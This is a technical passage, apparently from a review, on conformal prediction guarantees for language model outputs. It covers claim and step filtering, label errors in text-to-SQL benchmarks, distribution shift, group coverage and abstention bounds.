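Rubin-Toles and colleagues call an answer coherently factual if each step follows from the steps before it, the question and accepted knowledge. To enforce this, they ask GPT-4o to draw a deducibility graph, in which an arrow runs from one step to another if the second depends on the first. A step's ancestors are all the steps with a path of arrows to it. The graph may contain unnecessary arrows, but it must include every arrow a step needs.

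The filter works like this:

1. Keep every step that scores at least τ.
2. Go through the remaining steps in order and remove any with a missing ancestor.
3. Do this for every possible τ, which gives a chain of partial solutions.
4. For each calibration problem, find the thresholds at which the partial solution is coherently factual, and set τ by the same rule as for claims.

Each step's effective score is the lowest score among itself and its ancestors, and the step is kept exactly when that score is at least τ. With the unweighted scores and τ = 0.5, only steps 1, 5 and 6 remain, because removing step 2 also removes its descendants, steps 3 and 4.

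To avoid such losses, the method averages each step's score with the median score of the steps that depend on it. Step 2 has a low score, but the steps that depend on it have fairly high scores, so its average rises to 0.55. At the same τ, the weighted scores keep steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Step 4 is correct but is still removed, though no remaining step depends on it. The published output for this problem also lost one correct step that the other steps didn't depend on.

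One could instead calibrate claim by claim and then remove the unsupported steps. This gives coherent text but removes more than the target requires, because the second removal takes out some errors that calibration had already counted. Calibrating on the coherent partial solutions accounts for that removal, so it can use a lower τ.

On GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached 90 per cent coherent factuality while keeping close to 80 per cent of the claims, and 85 per cent while keeping nearly 90 per cent. Filtering claim by claim did not reach the target for coherent factuality. But at an error level of 10 per cent, only 64 per cent of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as without the graph.

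The partial solutions are also good starting points. When the researchers asked the model to complete them at ε = 10 per cent, the error rate fell from 28 to 11 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for solutions filtered claim by claim. The guarantee does not cover the completed solutions, because the model adds new steps.

The lower bound on coverage holds for any graph, even a bad one, if people judge the partial solutions directly. To save work, Rubin-Toles and colleagues instead calibrated with labels for single steps, which are reliable only if the graph is right. When they tested against direct judgements, coverage on MATH was as intended. All of the first ten graphs from GPT-4o met the formal definition, but only four of ten from Llama 3.1 70B did. The graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained cycles, since the facts of a life do not follow from each other.

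### Learned scores and rewriting

Scoring steps by how often they recur across a model's answers can remove valid steps from an unusual argument. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes a solution with 12 correct steps that uses Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. GPT-5-mini rarely used this approach again, so key steps scored zero and the filter removed all 12. When the researchers trained a score on 30 features, such as a step's position and its links in the graph, the filter kept nine steps.

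Training the score uses a smooth approximation of each yes-or-no decision in the filter, so that gradient descent can adjust the weights. Calibration still uses the original filter, so the guarantee holds. At ε = 3 per cent on MATH, the trained score preserved 1.76 steps per solution, compared with 0.73 for repetition, but this is only a quarter of the 7.3 steps in an average solution. A perfect detector could have met the same target by withholding 16 per cent of all solutions and leaving the rest whole, because about 81 per cent had no errors. At ε = 2 per cent or lower, the method removed everything.

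All these filters run after the model has finished writing. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the filter during writing, using a learned estimate of the risk in the whole graph so far. Errors in this estimate do not invalidate the coverage guarantee.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) extends coherent factuality to scientific text by requiring each step to agree with physical law as well as follow from earlier steps. In a problem about a block on a slope, a checker rejects the step "Normal force does work", and the model writes a new one from the steps already accepted. The checks combine fixed rules, such as conservation of energy, with a neural network's assessment.

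On PhyX, a set of physics problems with pictures, 91.7 per cent of the output was scientifically valid at ε = 10 per cent, but only 50.1 per cent of the final answers were correct. Valid steps evidently do not always lead to the correct answer. At a 90 per cent target, the method kept 80 per cent of the claims, while filtering the claims separately kept 65 per cent. The method took an average of 53 seconds per problem.

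It is hard to tell how much the method contributed. Mo and colleagues say they built it on a model called Doubao, but they report identical scores for GPT-4 and for their baseline without the method.

Rewriting also complicates the guarantee. If the threshold τ determines when the model must rewrite a step, changing τ changes the text, so the outputs at two thresholds are no longer parts of one answer. The usual proof still works if the rules for rewriting are fixed in advance, the calibration answers come from the same process, and a separate threshold then filters the finished text.

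### Stress tests from 2026

The tests so far drew calibration and test answers from the same source. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately drew them from different sources, using systems that give the model reference material along with the question.

In one test, the filter was calibrated on 50 sets of claims from GPT-4 and then applied to answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The share of correct texts fell below the target, with a large drop on MATH. With some scores, the share stayed closer to the target, but only because many more true claims were removed, and this improvement did not extend to other models.

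In another test, the researchers replaced 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the true claims with plausible false ones. Correctness dropped sharply as this share rose. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored correctness, but many more outputs were then empty. Calibration now accounted for how common the false claims were, but the scores still did not distinguish them from true ones.

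Larger models did not reliably give better scores. A small network trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or outperformed language models many times its size. It needs about a thirtieth as much computation as gpt-oss-20b for a text of the same length, according to figures listed by Chen and colleagues.

Empty outputs can hide poor results even when calibration is sound. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered answers from systems that search in several rounds, with each search building on the last. They used two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, on three sets of questions. These are the ranges over the six combinations:

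| | Without filtering | Filtered, ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without an unsupported claim | 56–76% | 96–97% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 4–31% |
| Answers that are not empty | – | 10–51% |

In the first row, empty answers count as successes. In the combination with the most empty answers, only 9.7 per cent of answers contained any text. Between 2.8 and 4.2 per cent of all answers contained an unsupported claim, which an empty answer cannot. So between 29 and 43 per cent of the non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim, although the nominal error level was 5 per cent. In the best combination, the figure was between 5 and 8 per cent.

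This is partly due to the small calibration sets. With 30 questions and ε = 5 per cent, the marginal rule allows no misses, so a single false claim with a high score raises τ for every new question. Rehman and Yeh recommend reporting correctness alongside the share of claims and answers kept.

### Gaps that show and gaps that don't

Text still reads well after a claim is removed, so readers can't see that anything is missing. In a program, `??` marks the removed part, although the program no longer runs. GPT-4's biography of the journalist Michael Valpy gave a date and place of birth and mentioned three nominations for a literary prize. The filtered version omits these details but reads like a complete short biography. In Mohri and Hashimoto's method, GPT-4 merges the remaining claims into smooth prose without marking the gaps, although a system could easily mark them. The guarantee for the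 claims applies to this prose only if GPT-4 adds and drops nothing when it merges them.

The formal guarantee for partial programs is also stronger than the one for text, because filling the marked holes can produce a complete correct program. For a text, the reference only has to entail the remaining claims, and it may contain more at any point. Claim filtering is therefore closer to the node check for programs, which tests whether the remaining parts are right but not whether anything else is missing.

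Removing a claim can make the remaining text misleading. Suppose an answer says that a drug is safe for adults and then that pregnant women should not take it. If an annotator accepts the first claim as a general rule and the filter removes the second, the remaining text counts as correct but could do harm. A deducibility graph would not prevent this, because neither claim follows from the other.

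Parts of a program depend on each other, as steps in a proof do, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues name code as a natural next application. A syntax tree shows which parts of a program contain which others, but not that line 9 uses a variable from line 2. If a method replaces line 2 with a hole, line 9 stays, and the reader has to notice that it depends on the missing line. With a graph of these dependencies, the method could remove both lines or mark line 9 as unsupported.

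A system can make a doubtful claim in prose vaguer instead of deleting it. For example, the false claim that Lincoln was born in Idaho could become the true claim that he was born in the United States. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) takes this approach and cites work by Goren and colleagues in which vaguer wording could do better than deletion in long texts.

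## What the guarantee assumes: correct labels, unchanged inputs and averages over inputs

The guarantees for filtering claims and for leaving holes in programs hold only if the calibration labels are correct and new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples. Even then, the guarantees are about an average over inputs, while the person who asked about stadiums and concerts cares about one query.

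### One database, many databases and two experts

Labels for database queries usually come from running them. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query on the benchmark's database. A wrong query can return the same result by accident. For example, if the database has no concerts from 2014, `t2.year > 2013` and `t2.year > 2014` return the same stadium, so the wrong query is labeled correct.

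Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how such labels affect a guarantee in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*. They used the simplest kind of prediction set, an abstention rule, in which the system either returns one query or abstains. For each of the 508 questions in Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of Spider, a model wrote 50 queries. The system ran them and grouped those with the same result. If the largest group contained a large enough share of the 50, the system returned a query from it, and otherwise it abstained.

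The researchers set the threshold for this share on half the questions, using the marginal rule at an error level of 10 per cent. With 254 calibration questions, the rule allows 24 wrong answers. The researchers then counted wrong answers on the other half, and repeated the whole procedure for 200 random splits.

Calibration always used the single database, but the researchers judged the test answers in several ways. The stricter automatic check required a query to agree with the reference on every database in a test suite of 25 to 60 databases with the same structure but different contents. For two of the four models, two SQL experts also judged every answer. They had to run each query, and they did not see the reference or the automatic labels. The table gives wrong answers as a share of all questions. The rows with expert labels are from a single run, and the other two rows are averages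 of three runs.

| Model | One database | Test suite | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYanSQL-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-14B | 10.0% | 18.1% | – |
| OmniSQL-32B | 9.5% | 19.0% | – |

The rule meets its guarantee when judged by the labels used in calibration. The test suite raised the measured risk by 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points, depending on the model and how the researchers split the questions. The experts put the risk at 20.0 and 17.2 per cent, about twice the guaranteed level.

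The experts agreed with each other on whether an answer was right or wrong for 97.9 per cent of the answers. They found about 5 per cent impossible to judge or ambiguous, and for these the table uses the test suite's label. If these answers are handled in other ways, the experts' figure is still 6 to 12 points above the reported one.

### A stricter check that errs both ways

One might expect the test suite to give a safe upper limit on the risk, since it accepts nothing that the single database rejects. For XiYanSQL it came out 7 points too low. The reason becomes clear from the answers on which both experts gave the same definite verdict, before any abstention:

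| | XiYanSQL-32B | Kwai-AutoSQL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the test suite, wrong according to the experts | 72 of 407 | 53 of 352 |
| Rejected by the test suite, right according to the experts | 36 of 57 | 72 of 113 |

The suite understates the risk for XiYanSQL, where overlooked errors outnumber false alarms, and overstates it for Kwai-AutoSQL-32B, where the reverse is true. For both models, more than 60 per cent of the rejected answers were correct.

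Many false alarms come from faulty reference queries. For a question about the mobile number of a student named Timmothy Ward, the reference query searches for the name in lower case, but the database has capitals, so the "correct" result is an empty table. For another, about which car model saves the most gasoline, the database stores mileage as text. The reference query sorts it alphabetically and returns a Citroen, while the language model's query converts the text to numbers and returns a Mazda. Liu and colleagues estimate from a separate expert review of 153 reference queries that 17.5 per cent of the 508 questions have a faulty reference query. Other false alarms come from ambiguous questions, or from generated databases with contents that no real database would have.

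A bad reference can also hide errors. If the model makes the same mistake as the reference, the two will agree no matter how many databases are used to compare them.

Checking only one kind of label can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. The researchers first had an AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, examine the answers that the test suite had rejected, and it classified only 35 per cent of them as real errors. Relabelling the rejected answers accordingly, while leaving the accepted ones alone, made the rule look too cautious, with a risk of 4.8 per cent for Kwai-AutoSQL-32B. When the experts checked both rejected and accepted answers, they found that the rule was not cautious enough.

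Calibrating with the test suite helps somewhat. Using it both to group and to label the queries reduced the risk, as judged by the experts, from 20.0 to 17.6 per cent for XiYanSQL and from 17.2 to 12.6 per cent for Kwai-AutoSQL-32B. The system achieved this by abstaining more often, and the risk stayed above the 10 per cent target in both cases.

The labels also affect which confidence score looks best. Scores based on grouping the results did better in all 16 combinations of score and model when the same databases also supplied the labels. For XiYanSQL, the score built with the test suite had an advantage of 8.3 points in how reliably it ranked right answers above wrong ones when the suite supplied the labels. With the experts' labels, the advantage was 1.5 points, which could be chance.

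### When wrong labels are harmless

Theoretical results on wrong labels are more reassuring, but they apply to a different kind of error. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) found in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that random mistakes usually make prediction sets larger than necessary, so coverage still holds but the sets are less informative.

Suppose 25 of 500 calibration photographs have random categories as labels. The model gives most of these categories a score near zero, so they count as misses. At an error level of 10 per cent, the marginal rule allows 49 misses. The wrong labels account for 25 of these, leaving 24 for the 475 correctly labelled photographs, so true coverage is about 95 per cent.

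Einbinder and colleagues saw a similar effect with real annotators. They calibrated an image classifier on labels from one annotator, which differed from the majority label of about 50 annotators on 5 per cent of the images. The sets contained the majority label 93 per cent of the time instead of 90.

The protection disappears when the wrong labels agree with the model. In one simulation, the researchers relabelled examples of the rarest category as the most common one, in both the training and the calibration data, and coverage fell below the target. They also prove that for any labels that are sometimes wrong, there is some score for which the errors reduce coverage. Execution labels can be wrong in this harmful way because they can mark the model's mistakes as correct, which removes misses from the count.

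If the labels hide a miss in a share ρ of examples, the true miss rate can be as high as ε + ρ, as with programs that RisCoSet accepts without testing. To keep the true rate within ε, the user has to calibrate at ε − ρ. Einbinder and colleagues give a correction of this form, but their printed formula raises the error level when it should lower it. For XiYanSQL, the experts' figure is 10.1 points above the reported one, so no error level would be low enough to guarantee a target of 10 per cent. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers a more precise correction for thresholds that the system keeps updating, but only for labels that are wrong at random and at a known rate.

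The same problem affects partial programs, because Khakhar and colleagues also took their reference queries from Spider. If 17.5 per cent of those queries are also defective and the error level is 15 per cent, up to 32.5 per cent of the sets might contain no correct query. The actual share is probably lower, because a hole that covers the faulty reference will often cover the corrected version as well.

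A user can test the labels before relying on them by having an expert judge a random sample of the outputs counted as correct during calibration. If the expert finds no errors in a sample of 90, the user can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such outputs contain hidden errors, by the same calculation as for the minimum number of calibration examples. Sampling the outputs counted as incorrect also shows whether the prediction sets are larger than necessary. Some faulty references can be found without an expert by running each one and checking for an empty result, numbers stored as text, or a join without a condition.

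### When the questions get harder

Suppose that the labels are perfect and that 82 per cent of the calibration questions are easy. At the chosen threshold, the sets cover 99 per cent of the easy questions and 50 per cent of the hard ones, which makes 90.2 per cent overall. After a few months, people begin to trust the system and ask it harder things:

| Share of hard questions | Coverage |
|---|---|
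| 18% (as in calibration) | 90.2% |
| 30% | 84.3% |
| 50% | 74.5% |
| 100% | 50.0% |

The model and the threshold are the same in every row. A smaller δ would not help much, because it only protects against an unlucky calibration set.

Questions from a different source are not always harder. Liu and colleagues also calibrated on questions about 9 of their 19 databases and tested on the other 10. The average risk, measured with the single-database labels, stayed between 8.9 and 11.0 per cent.

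### Reweighting the calibration set

If the user knows how the mix has changed, the old calibration examples can stand in for new ones. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, do this for the PAC guarantee. They assume covariate shift, which means that some inputs become more or less common while the correct output for any given input stays the same. Each input has an importance weight

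$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

where p(x) is its probability in the calibration data and q(x) its probability now. Let b be the largest weight. The method keeps each calibration example with probability w(x)/b and discards the rest. The remaining examples have the new mix, so the ordinary binomial count applies to them.

In the example, suppose half of the questions are now hard. A hard question has weight 0.50/0.18, or 2.78, and an easy one has weight 0.50/0.82, or 0.61. Of 500 calibration questions, the method keeps all 90 hard ones and about 90 of the 410 easy ones. With 180 examples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the binomial count allows 8 misses. The old threshold would give about 46, so the method has to choose a much more conservative τ.

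On average, n/b examples remain, so a large change in the inputs leaves few of them. If only 2 per cent of the calibration questions were hard and half of the new ones are, b is 25 and about 20 of the 500 examples remain, fewer than the 44 that any useful set requires at these settings. If the new questions include a type that the calibration set lacks, no finite weight exists.

The user usually has to estimate the weights, which requires a sample of new inputs but not their correct outputs. The user trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and computes the weights from its probabilities. Because these estimates may be wrong, Park and colleagues compute an interval for each weight and use the worst case, which is the upper end for every calibration example that the set misses and the lower end for every example it covers. They divide δ between the chance that the intervals are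 wrong and the chance that the calibration sample is unrepresentative. The intervals require an assumption about how smoothly the two distributions vary.

They tested this on image classifiers at ε = 0.1. In five of nine tests, sets calibrated without any correction missed the correct label for more than the allowed 10 per cent of images. The highest rate was 36.3 per cent, when the inputs changed from a mix of six picture styles to infographics alone. The corrected sets missed at most 7.8 per cent in any test, but on the infographics they contained 216 of the 345 categories on average, because the classifier was wrong about 71 per cent of these images.

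*Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that prediction sets with a PAC guarantee are uninformative if the shift in the input distribution is completely unknown.

The weights are harder to estimate for text, because there are so many possible prompts that few recur. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, train the classifier on an embedding of each prompt, a list of several hundred numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. A new prompt's weight can still be so large that the set has to include every answer, so they replace that weight with a fixed value, by default the largest weight in the calibration set.

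On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, this method gave more reliable coverage than standard calibration when the subject changed. It may work less well when the difficulty changes. If an easy and a hard question about concerts have almost the same embedding, they get almost the same weight.

### Changed settings and chosen inputs

Coverage can fall even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only how they ran a model. They varied the temperature, which is the number that temperature scaling adjusts, and the quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory.

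Changing the temperature after calibration can change which answers the prediction set contains. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, and calibration gives a threshold τ of 0.25. The set contains the first two answers. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the second answer drops out because its probability is now below τ, which was chosen at temperature 1.

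The researchers tested 12 combinations of settings on eight small models. In one comparison on multiple-choice questions, the coverage target was 90 per cent. Coverage was 90.2 per cent when calibration and use had the same settings, but when the settings differed it averaged 63.9 per cent and fell as low as 50.8 per cent. In other comparisons the effect was mild, and some mismatches raised coverage, so the settings alone don't predict the effect. The holes in a partial program also depend on token probabilities, so mismatched settings could affect coverage there too.

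If the possible settings are known, the user can calibrate separately for each combination and apply the most conservative threshold to all of them. Coverage then holds whichever combination is running, but the sets are larger.

Reweighting assumes that one can sample from the distribution of new inputs, which may not be possible when someone is looking for weaknesses in the system. In the example above, someone who asks only hard questions gets 50 per cent coverage without changing the system.

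*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) tests a safety monitor that sorts prompts into 14 categories. Its classifier, trained only on ordinary prompts, correctly classified 78.5 per cent of ordinary prompts and 59.1 per cent of prompts that people had reworded to evade it. A method that adjusts its sets during use kept coverage above its theoretical bound on the reworded prompts, but at a higher cost. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) shows that coverage can also fall when someone else controls the text around an unchanged question, and that there is then no fixed distribution to reweight towards.

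Some of these assumptions are easy to check. The user can record the model version and settings used in calibration, and recalibrate whenever one of them changes. The classifier that estimates the weights can also detect changes in the inputs. If it can distinguish recent prompts from calibration prompts, the source of the prompts has changed, though it may miss some changes.

Labelling some recent inputs is more reliable. If the true miss rate is 10 per cent, a sample of 100 examples has 18 or more misses only about 1 per cent of the time. If half of the questions had become hard, the sample would have about 25 misses on average, so it would usually reveal the problem.

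### Coverage for one particular query

Even when nothing has changed, the 90.2 per cent coverage in the example is an average over easy questions, where coverage is 99 per cent, and hard ones, where it is 50 per cent. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients overall but might still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for the others.

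Ideally the guarantee would hold for each input x separately:

$$\Pr\big[\,y\in C_Z(x)\mid x\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for almost every }x$$

A theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman rules this out, and Barber and colleagues restate it for numerical predictions. If a method has this property for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has no chance of occurring twice.

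The reason is that the calibration data contain no other example of such an input. Similar inputs may have similar answers, but a method that has to work for every distribution can't assume this. Prompts sometimes repeat, and one could calibrate on a single question if it came up hundreds of times. But most long requests occur only once, so the difficulty is much the same in practice.

### Coverage for groups

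A more modest aim is coverage within every group that makes up at least a share s of all inputs. There is an easy way to get this, which is to lower the overall error level to εs. For any such group G,

$$\Pr[\text{miss}\mid x\in G]\ \le\ \frac{\Pr[\text{miss}]}{\Pr[x\in G]}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon s}{s}\ =\ \varepsilon$$

To have 95 per cent coverage in every group containing at least a tenth of the inputs, the system needs 99.5 per cent coverage overall. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the data.

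A guarantee for every group of queries is hard to meet because it has to cover even groups that no one could recognise in advance. Suppose each query has a single correct answer and the system misses 2 per cent of all queries. Someone can form a group from all the missed queries and enough others to make up a tenth of the total. The miss rate in this group is 20 per cent.

The problem becomes much easier if the user names the groups beforehand, such as departments of a company or queries that join more than two tables. The system then calibrates a separate threshold for each group, and the ordinary proof applies within each one. If an input belongs to several groups, the system can use the most cautious of their thresholds.

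Each group then needs at least 44 calibration examples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. If the guarantee has to hold for ten groups at once, the simplest way is to set δ = 0.001 for each, which raises the minimum to 66 examples per group. The 90 hard questions in the 500-question example are enough, but at δ = 0.01 the binomial count allows only two misses among them.

Separate thresholds also lower coverage on the easy questions. Under the common threshold, 99 per cent coverage on easy questions offset 50 per cent on hard ones. With a separate threshold, coverage on easy questions need only be 90 per cent, so the method removes less code from their answers and the prediction sets miss the correct answer more often. It removes more code from the answers to hard questions. A user who wants to keep 99 per cent coverage on easy questions has to set a 99 per cent target for that group.

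The system must also be able to assign each input to a group without using the correct answer. It can count the tables a query joins, for example, but can't determine whether the query is hard for the model. Groups can also depend on the output. For instance, the adaptive error levels for claims hold within ranges of the stated probability.

There is a limit to how many groups one can include. Barber and colleagues describe it with the VC dimension, which here measures how freely the groups can divide up the inputs. Once it reaches 2n + 2 for n examples, a guarantee that must hold for all exchangeable data again requires prediction sets as large as a guarantee for every group would. Suppose an embedding has 1,024 numbers and the groups are all the sets of prompts that lie on one side of some flat boundary. The VC dimension is then 1,025, so even 511 examples are too few to avoid this.

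### Coverage among answered questions

The questions that a system answers also form a group, and this is the group that users see. The rule that Liu and colleagues tested counts abstentions as covered, so the error rate among the answers it gives can exceed ε, as it did for lists of sampled answers.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, aim for the share of correct answers among those the system gives. By Bayes' rule, this is

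$$\Pr[\text{correct}\mid\text{answered}]=\frac{\Pr[\text{answered}\mid\text{correct}]\cdot\Pr[\text{correct}]}{\Pr[\text{answered}]}$$

Suppose a model is right on 60 per cent of all questions. If the system answers 60 per cent of the questions and keeps 80 per cent of the correct answers, then 80 per cent of the answers it gives are right. But the proof uses the model's accuracy on the calibration set as if it were the true accuracy. With 500 examples, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the result is an estimate and not a strict guarantee.

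The binomial count can supply the guarantee. For a fixed threshold, the user counts errors only among the calibration questions that the system answers, and compares the count with the limit for that number of answered questions. The user can then test the thresholds in a fixed order, as with sets that are not nested, provided that the first threshold leaves enough answers to test.

The user can find differences hidden by the average by measuring coverage separately for each group of labelled test examples. With 100 easy and 100 hard questions, the difference between 99 per cent coverage on the easy ones and 50 per cent on the hard ones would be obvious. Small groups can look bad by chance. If true coverage is 90 per cent in each of 20 groups and each has 20 test examples, at least one group will have five or more misses more than half the time. A group that looks bad therefore needs testing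 on fresh examples before the user changes its threshold.

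## What the size of a set costs its user

Most remedies for low coverage, such as reweighting or a stricter error level, make prediction sets larger. How much this costs the user depends on what one counts. There are four common measures:

| Measure | Main use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | Lists of answers | Every program with a hole has infinitely many completions |
| Nodes removed | Partial programs | Some nodes are much harder to restore than others |
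| Claims removed | Prose and reasoning | A minor detail counts as much as the answer itself |
| Probability covered | Deciding what to remove | The model's probabilities may be far too high |

With the invented leaf values for the concert query, a set with a hole at the year covers 33 per cent of the probability, and adding a second hole at the grouping column raises this to 82 per cent. A method needs the covered probability to choose its holes, but this number measures the model's confidence, not the user's work.

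Node removal comes closer to the user's work. (The formula for size that Khakhar and colleagues print gives the share of nodes kept, which falls as the set grows, but their results report the share removed.)

### Equal removal, unequal work

Suppose a method removes a single leaf from the concert query. Here are two possible results, shortened:

```
A:  ... JOIN concert AS t2 ... WHERE t2.year > ??
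B:  ... JOIN ?? AS t2 ... WHERE t2.year > 2014
```

Node removal is the same for both. The user can complete A just by typing the year from their own question, but to complete B they have to find out which table records the concerts, which may mean reading the whole database schema. Someone who knows no SQL could finish A but probably not B.

Unlike node removal, the point score in *R-U-SURE?* also penalises errors that remain in the text. But A and B would still score the same, because code the user has to add counts as zero, however hard it is to find. Measuring that difficulty requires timing people as they work.

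The average share of nodes removed also does not show how the removals are spread across queries. A system that removes 45 per cent of the nodes on average over 100 queries may return 55 complete queries and 45 bare holes, so that 55 users have something they can run. It may also remove 45 per cent of every query, in which case no user has a query that runs.

### An ideal selector

The first of these two systems suggests a benchmark: a selector that can identify every wrong output and either returns an output whole or replaces it with a single hole. If 70 of 100 outputs are right and ε is 15 per cent, the selector may let through 15 of the 30 wrong outputs. It blanks the other 15, which removes 15 per cent of the nodes on average. In general, it blanks a share μ − ε of the outputs, where μ is the base error, the share that are wrong before any removal.

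A selector that was also given the location of each error could remove even less. If the faulty part made up a fifth of the nodes in each of those 15 queries, the selector would remove only 3 per cent of nodes on average.

At the other extreme is a selector that knows nothing and blanks outputs at random. If it blanks a share b, then μ(1−b) of all outputs are still wrong and visible, so b has to be at least 1 − ε/μ. The table compares both selectors with the 2023 method at ε = 15 per cent:

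| | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Model's top output is right | 70% | 74% |
| Removed by the ideal selector | 15% | 11% |
| Removed by random blanking | 50% | 42% |
| Removed by the 2023 method | 45% | 55% |

For SQL, the method removed only slightly less than random blanking, and for Python it removed more. A method can therefore reach this coverage, with about this much removed, without any information about where the errors are. Random blanking is still a poor way to run a system, since 30 per cent of the queries it does not blank are wrong.

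The comparison is slightly unfair to the 2023 method, because random blanking would also need a safety margin. Khakhar and colleagues do not give the size of their Python calibration set. If it had about 600 examples, the binomial count would raise average coverage to 88 per cent, and random blanking would also have to remove about 55 per cent.

### Where the code went

Even if the 2023 method had blanked every wrong SQL query, that would explain only 30 of the 45 percentage points. At least 15 points therefore came from correct queries, which lost at least a fifth of their nodes on average. For Python, the same subtraction leaves 29 points, so correct programs lost at least 39 per cent of their nodes on average.

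The main cause is probably that token probabilities are a poor way to find errors. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared confidence scores on eight datasets, with tasks such as answering trivia questions and finding names in text. On seven of them, scores based on token probabilities ranked a right output above a wrong one between 48 and 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Agreement among repeated samples did better, at 60 to 82 per cent.

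Fine-tuning can make this worse. In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to pick the tables and columns for a query and found that its token probabilities were close to 1 for both right and wrong choices. The SQL model in the 2023 experiments was also fine-tuned for its task.

Comparing each output with a single reference adds misses, because a correct query written in another form doesn't match. No confidence score could predict these misses, since a correct query gives no reason for low confidence.

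A second cause is that one threshold, τ, applies to all inputs. Calibration has to lower τ to cover a wrong query in which the model was fairly confident. Every other query whose leaf values add up to more than the new τ then loses code too. This affects long queries most.

Calibration slack accounts for very little of the gap for SQL. If all 7,000 examples were used for calibration, the binomial count allows about 980 misses, or 14 per cent, so the ideal selector would have to blank 16 per cent of the queries instead of 15.

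### A lower bound on abstention

Kotte gives a similar benchmark for systems that either answer or abstain, but there the error level ε limits the share of wrong answers among the answers given. In the ideal-selector calculation, ε limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs, and abstentions count as covered.

Let p be the share of inputs the system answers. At most εp of all inputs may get a wrong answer. The inputs on which the system abstains contain at most 1−p errors, because at worst every one of them would have been wrong. Together these must account for the whole base error, so μ ≤ εp + (1−p), which rearranges to

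$$\Pr[\text{abstain}] \;=\; 1-p\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

For μ = 30 per cent and ε = 15 per cent, the bound is 17.6 per cent. Out of 100 queries, the system leaves 17.6 blank and answers 82.4, of which 12.4 (15 per cent) are wrong. The earlier selector blanked only 15 queries, but 15 of its 85 answers (17.6 per cent) were wrong. With the Python figures, Kotte's bound is 12.9 per cent, compared with 11 per cent.

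The two targets hardly differ for an ideal selector but differ greatly for a poor one. Random blanking meets the overall target after removing half of the SQL queries, but it can never meet the target for given answers, because 30 per cent of those stay wrong however many queries it blanks. Kotte concludes that a system with an uninformative score has to abstain on everything.

Kotte also divides the abstention above the bound into two parts. One arises only for graded losses, such as the share of a form's fields that are wrong. When outputs are simply right or wrong, this part is zero, and all the excess comes from the score ranking some wrong outputs above right ones. A real system also needs a safety margin for calibration.

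Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, argue that when a system returns one answer or none, the relevant target is the error rate among the answers given. This rate is harder to calibrate because a stricter threshold can raise it. If two of ten answers are wrong and the system drops two right ones, the error rate rises from 20 to 25 per cent. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) points out that an earlier method, which used binary search to set the threshold, may therefore fail to find a valid one.

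Dong and Shinnou instead apply the Bonferroni correction to a grid of thresholds chosen in advance. But their printed algorithm omits the correction and takes its thresholds from the calibration data, so their theorem does not cover it.

Partial programs fit neither target well, because a query with one hole is somewhere between an answer and an abstention. A developer could report coverage separately for outputs that keep, say, at least half of their nodes, to show how much of the coverage comes from almost empty outputs.

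### When the model gets better

Both benchmarks fall as the base error falls. In Kotte's tests on finding names in news text, a model with 3 billion parameters had a base error of 42 per cent, so at ε = 10 per cent it had to abstain on at least 35.6 per cent of inputs. A model with 72 billion parameters had a base error of 24 per cent and had to abstain on at least 15.6 per cent. At ε = 30 per cent, the larger model met the target without abstaining.

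The method need not remove anything if the base error is far enough below ε for the full outputs to pass the binomial count reliably. With 500 calibration examples, ε = 10 per cent and δ = 1 per cent, the count allows 34 misses. A model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time passes in about 97 per cent of calibrations. A model that is wrong 8 per cent of the time also has a true error below ε, but it passes in only about 18 per cent of calibrations, and in the rest the method still removes code.

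When the full outputs pass, calibration is still useful as a test. The user gets ordinary programs along with the PAC guarantee.

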